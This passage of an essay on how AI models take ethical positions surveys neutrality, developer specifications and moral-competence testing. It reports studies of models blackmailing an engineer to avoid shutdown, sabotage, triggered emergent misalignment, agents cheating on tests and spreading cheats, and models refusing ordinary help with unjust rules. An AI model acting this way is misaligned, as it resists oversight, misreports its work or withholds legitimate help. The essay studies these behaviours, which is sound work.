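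The definitions leave out much of what makes a reply neutral or not. The formula represents both "I won't help you deceive her" and "I can't help with that" as ∅, although the first expresses a position that the second does not. The definition of avoidance is also too broad. If the user hopes for a "yes", a flat "no" may be far enough from *y*\* to count as avoidance. Fisher and colleagues clearly mean something else, since in their example a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the system replies with the ages of the children schools serve. They note that even stating the current share could look like endorsing it. Reasonable pluralism requires someone to choose the *m* viewpoints, and deciding which views are reasonable is partly a moral judgement. Rawls, their source for the idea, deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

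Reflective neutrality is the form of neutrality that least deserves the name. Fisher and colleagues compare it to a therapist who repeats a patient's thought in order to stay neutral, but a therapist who says "You feel you owe him this" hasn't agreed that the patient owes him anything. A system that advised loyal users to lie and scrupulous users not to would express a position every time, namely the one the user already preferred.

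### How models responded to political questions

Fisher and colleagues also examined which techniques models used to answer political questions. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since replaced them. The researchers decided in advance which technique suited each type of question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o came closest to their choices. It presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion and refused all 30 harmful questions. Meta's Llama 3.3 failed to refuse 30% of the harmful questions, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, failed to refuse 83%. On questions of opinion, R1 took a side without disclosing it 20.8% of the time, compared with 8.1% for Llama.

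GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 answers from each set of questions, with an agreement rate of 75%, so small differences between models mean little.

The results on human rights show that a test of neutrality can itself be partial. The researchers wrote 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time, which the researchers treated as excessive caution. Their choice is easy to defend, because a balanced survey of opinion on whether people may keep slaves would be as inappropriate as one on whether to drug the wife. But a government that rejected some of these rights would not consider the test neutral.

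### What developers and governments require

Developers have to make similar choices when they write the documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the February 2025 version encouraged thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions, provided the model did not promote an agenda. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. Objectivity remains the default, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one they would like. This rules out reflective neutrality unless someone requests it. A user could ask for the best case for covering for the brother and get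 it, but the model should not offer it just because earlier messages suggested strong family loyalty.

The reasons for restraint in OpenAI's Model Spec are moral. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may raise considerations that help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

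In the case of the brother's request, this approach protects the user's freedom to choose. But the wife also has choices to make about her marriage, and she can't make them well if the user lies to her. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another of the Spec's values as care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. A model that follows both values has to make a moral judgement about how to weigh the wife's interests against the user's freedom.

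In the version of its constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and, by default, not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This restraint applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic also discourages deliberate vagueness, so an open refusal is more acceptable than a change of subject.

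Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. But both documents make balance the default on divisive political questions. The contrast may matter more in private cases such as the brother's, where a person of good character would often give advice that a model following a rule of objectivity might withhold.

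In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set out two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, covers factual accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless users prompt for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. The rules do not directly govern what companies sell to the public.

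The order's exception for judgements that users can see resembles output transparency. The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Supporters can say that removing such content restores neutrality, while critics can say that singling out one side's ideas favours the other. This disagreement fits Fisher and colleagues' view that what looks neutral from one perspective may look biased from another.

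### Refusing to help people get round bad rules

Refusing to help can seriously harm someone who faces an unfair rule, though it may look like the safest technique to a developer. To study this, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) had a language model write 1,290 requests for help with breaking rules for *Blind Refusal*. In the control cases, the rule was just and properly applied. In the others, the authority had no right to impose the rule, the rule itself was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason to be an exception. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords and clubs. In one kind of case, the user wants to get round a housing policy that discriminates by family status. An automated check removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule.

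The researchers gave these requests to 18 model versions from seven families. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified each response as usable help, an outright refusal, or something else, such as sympathy or general legal information. When breaking the rule was justified, the models failed to give usable help in 14,650 of 19,430 responses, or 75.4%. They helped in the remaining 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the control cases, so they distinguished good rules from bad ones to some extent.

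Some of the refusals had another explanation. The automated checks flagged 57.4% of the requests about bad rules as needing knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to breach computer security. But the models also failed to help with 59.6% of the requests that weren't flagged.

The GPT-5.4 models were the most restrictive, helping with 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests about bad rules. xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of them but also with 33.5% of the control cases, so it was more permissive but not more discerning. Claude and Gemini did best. The philosopher Seth Lazar, one of the three researchers, suspects that OpenAI's Model Spec explains the GPT results. He complains in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the Spec instructs models to be "toadies". The experiment can't confirm that the Spec is the cause, because the companies' models differ in many other ways. OpenAI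 has since changed both the Spec and its models.

These cases fit the narrower claim about inaction much better than the brother's request does. A landlord already has the rule and the power to enforce it, so refusing to help the tenant usually leaves the landlord with the advantage. A single refusal may still express no view of the rule. But a model that helps with most everyday requests and declines hundreds of these consistently treats the existence of a rule as a reason not to help, even when the rule is absurd, and this favours compliance. The study did not test whether the same models would help a landlord *enforce* the discriminatory policy. If they would, their refusals to tenants could not count as neutral between landlord and tenant.

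Pattison and colleagues call the refusals blind because they think the models decline without regard to whether the rule is defensible. They report that the models discussed what might be wrong with the rule in 57.5% of the cases about bad rules, and often refused anyway. But human reviewers found that the automated judge overcounted such discussion, so the true figure is probably lower. The judge also classified about 70% of the unhelpful responses as mentioning some harm separate from breaking the rule, such as legal exposure for the user. The researchers think this figure is too high as well, but any refusal based on such a harm was not blind in their sense.

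Some responses that the study counts as unhelpful may also express a more considered position. A response that explains how to challenge the housing policy in court, but not how to evade it, supports the view that people should contest unjust rules openly. Rawls similarly thought that civil disobedience should be public. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may reasonably reject that view, and advice based on it will do little to help her keep her home.

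## Whether ethical positions are designed or arise incidentally

Most of the models that Pattison and colleagues tested refused to help people get round indefensible rules, but the experiment could not show whether any developer had wanted this. The refusals may be designed, meaning that developers deliberately trained the models to produce them, or incidental, a by-product of something developers did for another reason, such as training models not to help burglars. The same doubt applies to most settled dispositions a model might have.

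### Rules from above and learning from below

Before language models became common, researchers mostly discussed how a designer should put ethics into a machine. In *Moral Machines* (2009), the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen divided the methods into top-down and bottom-up. In a top-down method, the designer picks an ethical theory or a code such as the Ten Commandments, works out what the machine must know and calculate to follow it, and programs that in. In a bottom-up method, the designer lets the machine learn acceptable conduct from examples, trial and error, or rewards, much as children do, without stating a theory.

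Both methods have familiar weaknesses. Rules conflict, and theories can require impossible calculations. A utilitarian machine advising on the brother's alibi would have to estimate what the lie would do to a marriage over many years. A machine that learns from examples may learn something its teachers didn't intend. Wallach and Allen thought a good artificial moral agent would probably need to combine the two methods.

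Whether an ethical position is top-down or bottom-up is a poor guide to whether it is designed or incidental. For example, a programmer may write a rule against lying with dishonest salesmen in mind. If the machine must also answer every question, the rule makes it tell a violent husband where his wife is staying, which the programmer never intended.

Learning from examples can also be highly deliberate, as it was with Delphi. Its developers started with a language model with 11 billion parameters that already answered common-sense questions well. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million examples of people's written moral judgements about everyday situations. Some examples pair a situation with a short comment, such as "it's rude". Others are questions about whether a moral statement is right, or which of two acts is more acceptable.

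The developers chose the sources and the format, so they clearly meant Delphi to learn that some things are rude, but it also learned things they did not intend. Early users found that Delphi would approve of genocide if they added that it made everybody happy. Presumably no annotator had taught it that, and the most likely explanation is that cheerful phrases usually accompanied harmless acts in the training examples. The developers thought that learning from examples needed some top-down constraints, and they cited John Rawls's view that moral theory and common-sense judgements should correct each other.

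### What a model absorbs from ordinary text

Delphi's developers set out to teach moral judgement, but Patrick Schramowski and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model can pick up moral associations without being taught them deliberately. They used a version of BERT adapted for comparing whole sentences. BERT is a 2018 Google model that learned to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles.

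BERT turns a sentence into a list of hundreds of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. The researchers entered questions about whether one should do various things, ranging from kind to terrible, and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the resulting points varied most. That direction ran roughly from acts people approve of to acts they condemn. The researchers could then give any new phrase a moral score by measuring how far along the direction its point lay, which is the dot product **v** · **u** of the phrase's list of numbers **v** and the direction **u**. The scores correlated strongly with human ratings. A related method from the same group scored killing time as acceptable and killing people as unacceptable.

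These results fit Heylighen's argument that a model that learns to predict human writing also absorbs the writers' values. But BERT did not give users advice, and a score along one direction is far from enough to show a stable disposition. After pretraining, later models can continue a passage from almost any moral perspective, so the perspective users encounter depends heavily on post-training.

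### Training on people's preferences

In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, which gives each reply a score *r*. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B comes as close as possible to

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

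If A scores two points higher than B, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A about 88% of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce replies with high scores.

Suppose raters consistently prefer replies that tell the user not to lie for the brother. The model will learn to give that advice, and will probably say the same about sisters and colleagues. Whether the developers designed this position depends largely on what they asked the raters to do. If they asked raters to favor honest advice, they designed it. If they only asked which reply was more helpful, the position came from the raters, and the developers may not know that the model has it. Raters also tend to like replies that agree with them, so preference training can make a model side with whoever is asking, even though developers did not set out to produce flattery.

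### Emergent misalignment

Much narrower training can also change how a model answers moral questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 short exchanges about programming. In each exchange, a user asked for ordinary code, and the reply contained a security hole without mentioning it. None of the exchanges discussed morality. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They classed about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

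Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for, for instance to teach a computer security class. The flaws alone therefore cannot explain the result. Insecure code suggests that whoever wrote it was being helpful if the user requested it for a lesson, but was betraying the user if it was added without their knowledge. In another experiment, the insecure code appeared only in exchanges containing a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers mainly when the trigger was present, so a test without it could easily have missed the problem.

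### One character among many

One explanation, which researchers at Anthropic call the persona selection model, extends the role-play account to post-trained models. It holds that a model learns to play many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out one of them as the assistant. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, describe this as a useful framework, in which the effect of training depends on what sort of assistant would have produced the examples.

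A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce Betley's result. Suppose that before the extra training, a trustworthy assistant has a probability of 99% and a malicious one 1%. The trustworthy assistant leaves an unrequested hole in 2% of its programs, by mistake, and the malicious one does so in 60%. After one example of insecure code, the probability of the malicious character is

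(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 23%.

After two examples, the probability is about 90%. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would have supplied it, so the examples would hardly change the probabilities. Training does not actually perform this calculation, and a model that misbehaved in a fifth of its answers had not switched completely from one character to another. Still, the account explains why the user's request made such a difference. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better.

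The account also implies that the same examples can teach different values, depending on what the model already associates with them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing the preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the affordability model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the America model took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. A developer could not have predicted either result from the conversations alone.

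### Training on a constitution

Some developers write down the character they want their models to have. In Anthropic's original method, from 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own replies using written principles, then replaced human raters in comparing replies. The company's current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is much longer. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models, and lists several Claude models as authors. Anthropic says that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior" but that the behaviour may not always reflect the document's ideals.

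Claude 4 showed an especially clear mismatch between intended and actual behavior. In a fictional test, the model worked as a company's email agent and learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, and concluded that the cause was mostly a gap in the training. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, it apparently fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story, often science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. Consistent with the persona account, the model behaved considerably worse in a related test about sabotaging cancer research when the scenario gave the AI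 a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct in three tests, involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not misbehave. The rate of misconduct across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Using Anthropic's preference model to pick the responses reduced misconduct even less, probably because that model was unreliable in such situations. The researchers then added instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values while writing the responses, and removed those instructions before training. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

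They got a similar improvement from very different material, conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, much like the user whose brother wants an alibi, and the assistant gives a careful answer that fits the constitution. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of imitation tests. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. So training a model to advise people about right and wrong changed what it did when it could act for itself.

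Claude Sonnet 4 produced this advice by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%. The most effective step in carrying out Anthropic's design therefore relied on moral judgement that Claude Sonnet 4 had already acquired, partly by accident, in earlier training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories involved blackmail, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. A large enough mixture of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But models trained this way gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully taken on the character.

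Li and colleagues obtained similar results outside Anthropic's models. They trained one of the open Qwen models on documents about the intended values and then on example conversations. In tests where an AI agent discovers that its company may replace it, the rate of harmful conduct fell from 68% to 5%. Training the model to reason about the values in its replies, without the documents, left the rate at 48%.

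They also compared three versions of a written specification with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the reasons for them, and one added many detailed subrules. A model that learned only the rules sometimes reinterpreted its safety policies to justify doing harm. One Qwen model did this in 20% of cases, compared with 12% when subrules were added and 2% when reasons were added. The result lends some support to what Wallach and Allen call top-down design, though the method works by learning.

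These successes have not made designed positions reliable. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Training on the imitation tests likewise reduced misconduct on similar tests but not on separate audits. A developer can therefore design the position a model expresses in situations the developer anticipated without giving the model a settled disposition.

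### How agents pick up cheating from one another

A model's conduct can also change after training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) describes 17 experiments that gave about 20,000 AI agents programming problems with one incorrect visible test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent that tailored its code to the tests anyway expressed a position through its conduct, since it put passing them ahead of an explicit rule.

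OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's code. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Across ten comparisons, seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 119.

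In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no one to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence only described the procedure, but it affected behavior more than some deliberate attempts to teach values have.

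Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission. Psychologists have found that people break rules more readily when they see others do so and meet with approval, and a model that learned from human text and human ratings may respond in a similar way. If so, the models imitate people's conformity as well as their conversation. But the record also showed the agents how to pass a test that no honest solution had passed, which would explain why many of them copied cheats that the system had rejected. Both explanations are probably partly right.

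Exposure to cheating did not give the agents a lasting disposition to cheat, and the models' weights did not change. Within the same conversation, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. These models may have a settled readiness to do as the group does, which would lead them to be honest in one team and cheat in another.

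Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this tendency, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, but cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in mathematics that began when an agent itself discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproved conjecture trivially true. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good technique. The group had soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

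### How models from different developers diverge

If a model's positions came mainly from pretraining, models from different companies should give similar moral answers, because the companies train on much of the same public text. *Philosophy Bench* (Brady and Mandel, 2026) measures how much their answers differ. It gives models 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline, and in another, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a child in a cancer study. Three models judge by majority vote whether each response leans towards duties or outcomes.

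The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that the models differed considerably. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would break a duty, and Claude models stood out most on honesty, often refusing a task rather than deceiving someone. xAI's Grok 4.2 gave the most weight to outcomes and did most of what users asked with little discussion of the ethics. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had the lowest rate of outright mistakes, 12.8%, but mostly avoided moral language and relied on what the user wanted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most when instructed to reason from duties or from outcomes. The companies have since released newer models. The three judges were also versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, so some of them were grading their own answers.

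Differences this large probably come from post-training, but that does not show that anyone designed them. Claude's honesty matches a stated aim, since its constitution sets standards of honesty "substantially higher" than ordinary human ones. The GPT models' reluctance to moralise could follow from OpenAI's default of objectivity, or from raters who dislike lectures. Grok's compliance could reflect a decision by xAI to let users do as they like, or less safety training. A benchmark measures a disposition but not its origin. Finding the origin requires changing one part of the training and keeping the rest the same, as Li and colleagues did with their cheese documents.

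### Whether a position can be both

For a single developer and a single disposition, "designed" and "incidental" are mutually exclusive, since Anthropic either aimed at honesty when it trained Claude or did not. But a disposition usually has several causes, and a developer may have intended only some of them. Claude's honesty depended on Anthropic's documents and also on an idea of honesty from pretraining that nobody had arranged. In the cheese experiment, a developer who had chosen only the conversations would have designed every preference about cheese, but the resulting taste for cheap art would have been unintended.

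Whether a position is designed or incidental can also change from one model to the next. A developer that notices an accidental habit and likes it can train later models to keep it. A designed trait can also become incidental, because developers often train new models on replies written by an older "teacher" model. Engels and Nanda examined three traits that a version of Google's Gemini had and comparable models lacked: expressing negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a test like Anthropic's. They traced the confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher. If a company deliberately gave a teacher a moral disposition, a later model could inherit it in the same way without anyone deciding that it should.

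Different parts of a chatbot's advice about the brother often have different origins, so the advice may be only partly designed. The developers may have intended the honesty, the raters may have preferred the gentle tone, and the assumption that wives deserve an explanation may have come from advice columns in the training data.

### Side effects that developers leave in place

A developer that discovers an accidental position can try to remove it or leave it alone. If the developer leaves it alone, it is hard to say whether the developer has chosen the position. Philosophers have long argued over a similar distinction in the ethics of war. According to the doctrine of double effect, a pilot who bombs civilians to spread terror intends their deaths, while a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, does not. Defenders of the doctrine think this difference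 can affect whether the act is permissible, but they think the second pilot must still take the deaths into account.

In ordinary usage, whether a side effect counts as intentional can depend on whether it is good or bad. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. People may therefore be more likely to think a developer intended a model's bad habits than its good ones.

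Choosing a position is different from choosing to release a system that has it. Anthropic never wanted Claude to blackmail anyone, but it had seen the behaviour in tests before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Releasing the model was a choice, and Anthropic could reasonably defend it on the grounds that the test scenarios were artificial and that it had published the results. It could not have defended the release by calling the blackmail an accident, because it already knew about the behaviour.

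How far a developer can fairly be held responsible depends on what it could have foreseen and done. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers their findings mixed with invented ones, and the researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising. Being surprised would have been a good excuse for a company that caused the same problem a year earlier, but it no longer is. Developers may get better at foreseeing such problems. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could let developers trace an unwanted trait to its cause.

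Removing a trait can be harder than finding it. Engels and Nanda report that filtering out the training examples that display a bad trait often fails to remove it. With some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts did not get rid of the blackmail or the confusion about dates, but having a different teacher model answer them did. A developer that has tried and failed to remove a position has not chosen it in the same way as a developer that never tried. But it can still delay the release, restrict what the system may do or warn its users. If it does none of these, it has decided that releasing the system is worth accepting the position.

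Sometimes the remedy is cheap. Vaid recommends that a system mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests as well as the visible ones, and that warnings from honest agents reach the team before then. Early warnings worked far better. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about a cheat already marked as accepted. These decisions are usually made by people at the company that deploys the agents, which may not be the company that trained the model. If they know about these results and skip the hidden tests to save money, they have chosen to run a system in which cheating spreads, even though cheating was not their goal.

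## Whether good moral answers show more than imitation

We can know where a model's advice came from without knowing whether the model gives it for good reasons. A chatbot might advise the user not to lie for the brother because it has registered that the wife would be deceived, or only because advice columns usually give that advice. Its words could be the same in both cases, and researchers disagree about whether any test can distinguish the two cases.

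### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000, the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted Turing's game to morality in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. In their simplest version, interrogators may ask only moral questions, and the machine passes if they can't pick it out more often than chance. One attraction is that the testers don't have to agree on a moral theory first.

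This version rewards people and machines that talk well about morality, and a kind person may be bad at explaining herself. Allen and colleagues therefore suggested another version, in which the interrogator reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine actually did, without identifying details. In this version, a machine could fail by behaving better than people. Suppose that people who find a wallet sometimes keep the money, and the machine never does. An interrogator who knows this could identify the machine by its honesty. For the machine to pass, its designers would have to make it keep the money sometimes, just as Turing's machine makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

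The comparative Moral Turing Test removes this incentive by asking the interrogator which party acted less morally, rather than which one is the machine. The machine passes if interrogators choose it no more often than they choose the human. Allen and colleagues saw that this standard might still be too low, because ordinary human conduct is far from ideal. A machine could also pass despite a rare but disastrous act, because the result is an average. For example, a machine that returned 99 wallets and attacked the owner of the hundredth could win most of the comparisons.

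Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that versions of the test measure conversation, whereas morality is mainly about what people do. The objection is strongest against the question-and-answer version. The paired descriptions concern actions, but whoever writes them decides which facts the interrogator sees.

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a 2024 experiment with GPT-4, gives some support to Allen and colleagues' worry about superior machines. People rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above human ones but could still tell which were which.

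### Deception and the value of a pass

In 2016, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued that imitation is the wrong basis for any moral test. A machine can pass by deceiving the judges, or by reasoning badly to answers that sound right. A test based on human standards may also let a machine behave worse than it could. They would replace the test with verification, in which designers build systems whose reasoning others can inspect and whose conduct reliably follows from that reasoning. This is a good standard for a machine with explicit rules, but nobody yet knows how to meet it for a large language model. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a moral verdict rests on the considerations that matter.

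In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Bohn defends passing the test as a sufficient condition for an artificial intelligence to act morally. Failing would prove nothing, so a machine that failed by being too honest would not count against the test. Deception is more of a problem, because a machine that passed by deception without acting morally would show that passing is not sufficient. Diane Proudfoot replied in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* later that year, and Bohn answered in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

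What a pass would prove depends on how one understands Turing's original game. Proudfoot has elsewhere distinguished three views of it. On the behaviourist view, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive view, success is evidence that the machine can imitate or duplicate relevant features of a thinking human brain. On the response-dependence view, which Proudfoot defends, a machine thinks if people playing the game react to it as a thinking thing.

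The behaviourist view would give Bohn what he needs, but a critic who worries about deception will reject it. On the inductive view, a pass is useful evidence but not sufficient. The response-dependence view is harder to extend to morals. Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind, which is reasonable for intelligence. But if moral agency likewise depended on people's reactions, it would be hard to distinguish from perceived morality, and a successful fraud would be a moral agent until someone exposed it.

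Bohn's claim is easier to defend if "acting morally" means only doing the right thing. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives every customer the correct change because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but Kant denied that the act had moral worth, since a shopkeeper with that motive would cheat if cheating paid.

### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities draw a similar distinction in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate answers by whatever means, while moral competence is producing them because one recognises and responds to the relevant moral reasons. Freire and colleagues explain that the terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky. He used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge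 of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can make a grammatical slip without losing any knowledge of grammar. In people, competence usually explains good performance, so we infer competence from performance. That inference is less safe for a system trained on a huge number of other people's answers.

A right answer may come from reasoning about the case or from reproducing patterns in the training data, and the answer alone does not show which. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, says in UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, that people who talk of AI's "moral expertise" assume a capacity for which no tests exist. He doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

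Some philosophers reserve "competence" for beings that care about others and can bear responsibility. Freire and colleagues say current language models lack competence in that strong sense. Haas and colleagues propose tests of only whether a system's answers depend on the right considerations. A machine might pass these tests without feeling anything. That would be enough for some of the capacities on Semler's list, but not for Véliz.

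The proposed tests are adversarial, meaning that their designers try to make a facsimile fail. The tests use situations that a model is unlikely to have seen and that resemble familiar cases but have different right answers. They also change one detail at a time to check whether the model's answer changes only when it should. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week should make no difference.

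### One adversarial test worked through

An example in the *Nature* paper involves artificial insemination within a family. *Moral evaluations*, which Moore and Gottlieb wrote for a Stanford class, describes a similar case. A married couple want a child, but the husband is infertile, and his father agrees to help. In one version, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents. In another, he insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it.

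The case is a good test because the clinic version resembles incest. The baby would be the husband's genetic half-brother, and a description of the plan contains many of the words found in condemnations of incest. But the plan involves no sex, and the baby's genetic parents would not be blood relatives. A model that relied on the resemblance might condemn the donation for the wrong reason.

The two versions differ in several ways, so a model that accepted one and condemned the other might be responding to the sex, the secrecy, the pressure or merely the reassuring word "licensed". A tester could add more versions to find out which.

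| Version | What a competent answer should do |
|---|---|
| Clinic donation, with everyone informed and willing | Not call it incest; possibly raise concerns about what to tell the child |
| The same, on a different weekday or as a multiple-choice question | Give the same judgement for the same reasons |
| Clinic donation, hidden from the husband | Object to the deception |
| Sex, with everyone informed and willing | Explain what the sex changes, without inventing any deception |
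| Sex, at the father's insistence and hidden from the husband | Object to both the pressure and the deception |

A model that approved of the hidden donation because a clinic was involved would be reacting to the vocabulary. A model that condemned the open donation would not necessarily be incompetent, since some religious traditions reject all sperm donation. Its competence would depend on whether its reason applied to the case. "The husband is being deceived" would be false, but "a third person should not be involved in conception" would at least be relevant. Haas and colleagues think no clever test can solve the problem of this variation between cultures, and suggest that culturally specific evaluations may be necessary.

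The tester can also question the answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* does this with the critical questions that argumentation theorists attach to common patterns of argument. It assumes that a facsimile should fail when someone challenges particular steps in its reasoning. If the model calls the donation incest, for example, the tester can ask which two relatives had sex. But models often give in to pressure, so the tester should also challenge a correct answer with a bad objection. It is a good sign when a model abandons a mistake, but only if it doesn't abandon sound reasons just as easily.

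Even a perfect result would be limited evidence, and weaker still for models trained after the test was published, because they may have learned the answers. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new cases.

Few earlier studies tested models in this way. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the answers with a reference standard. Only 33 asked for justifications, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

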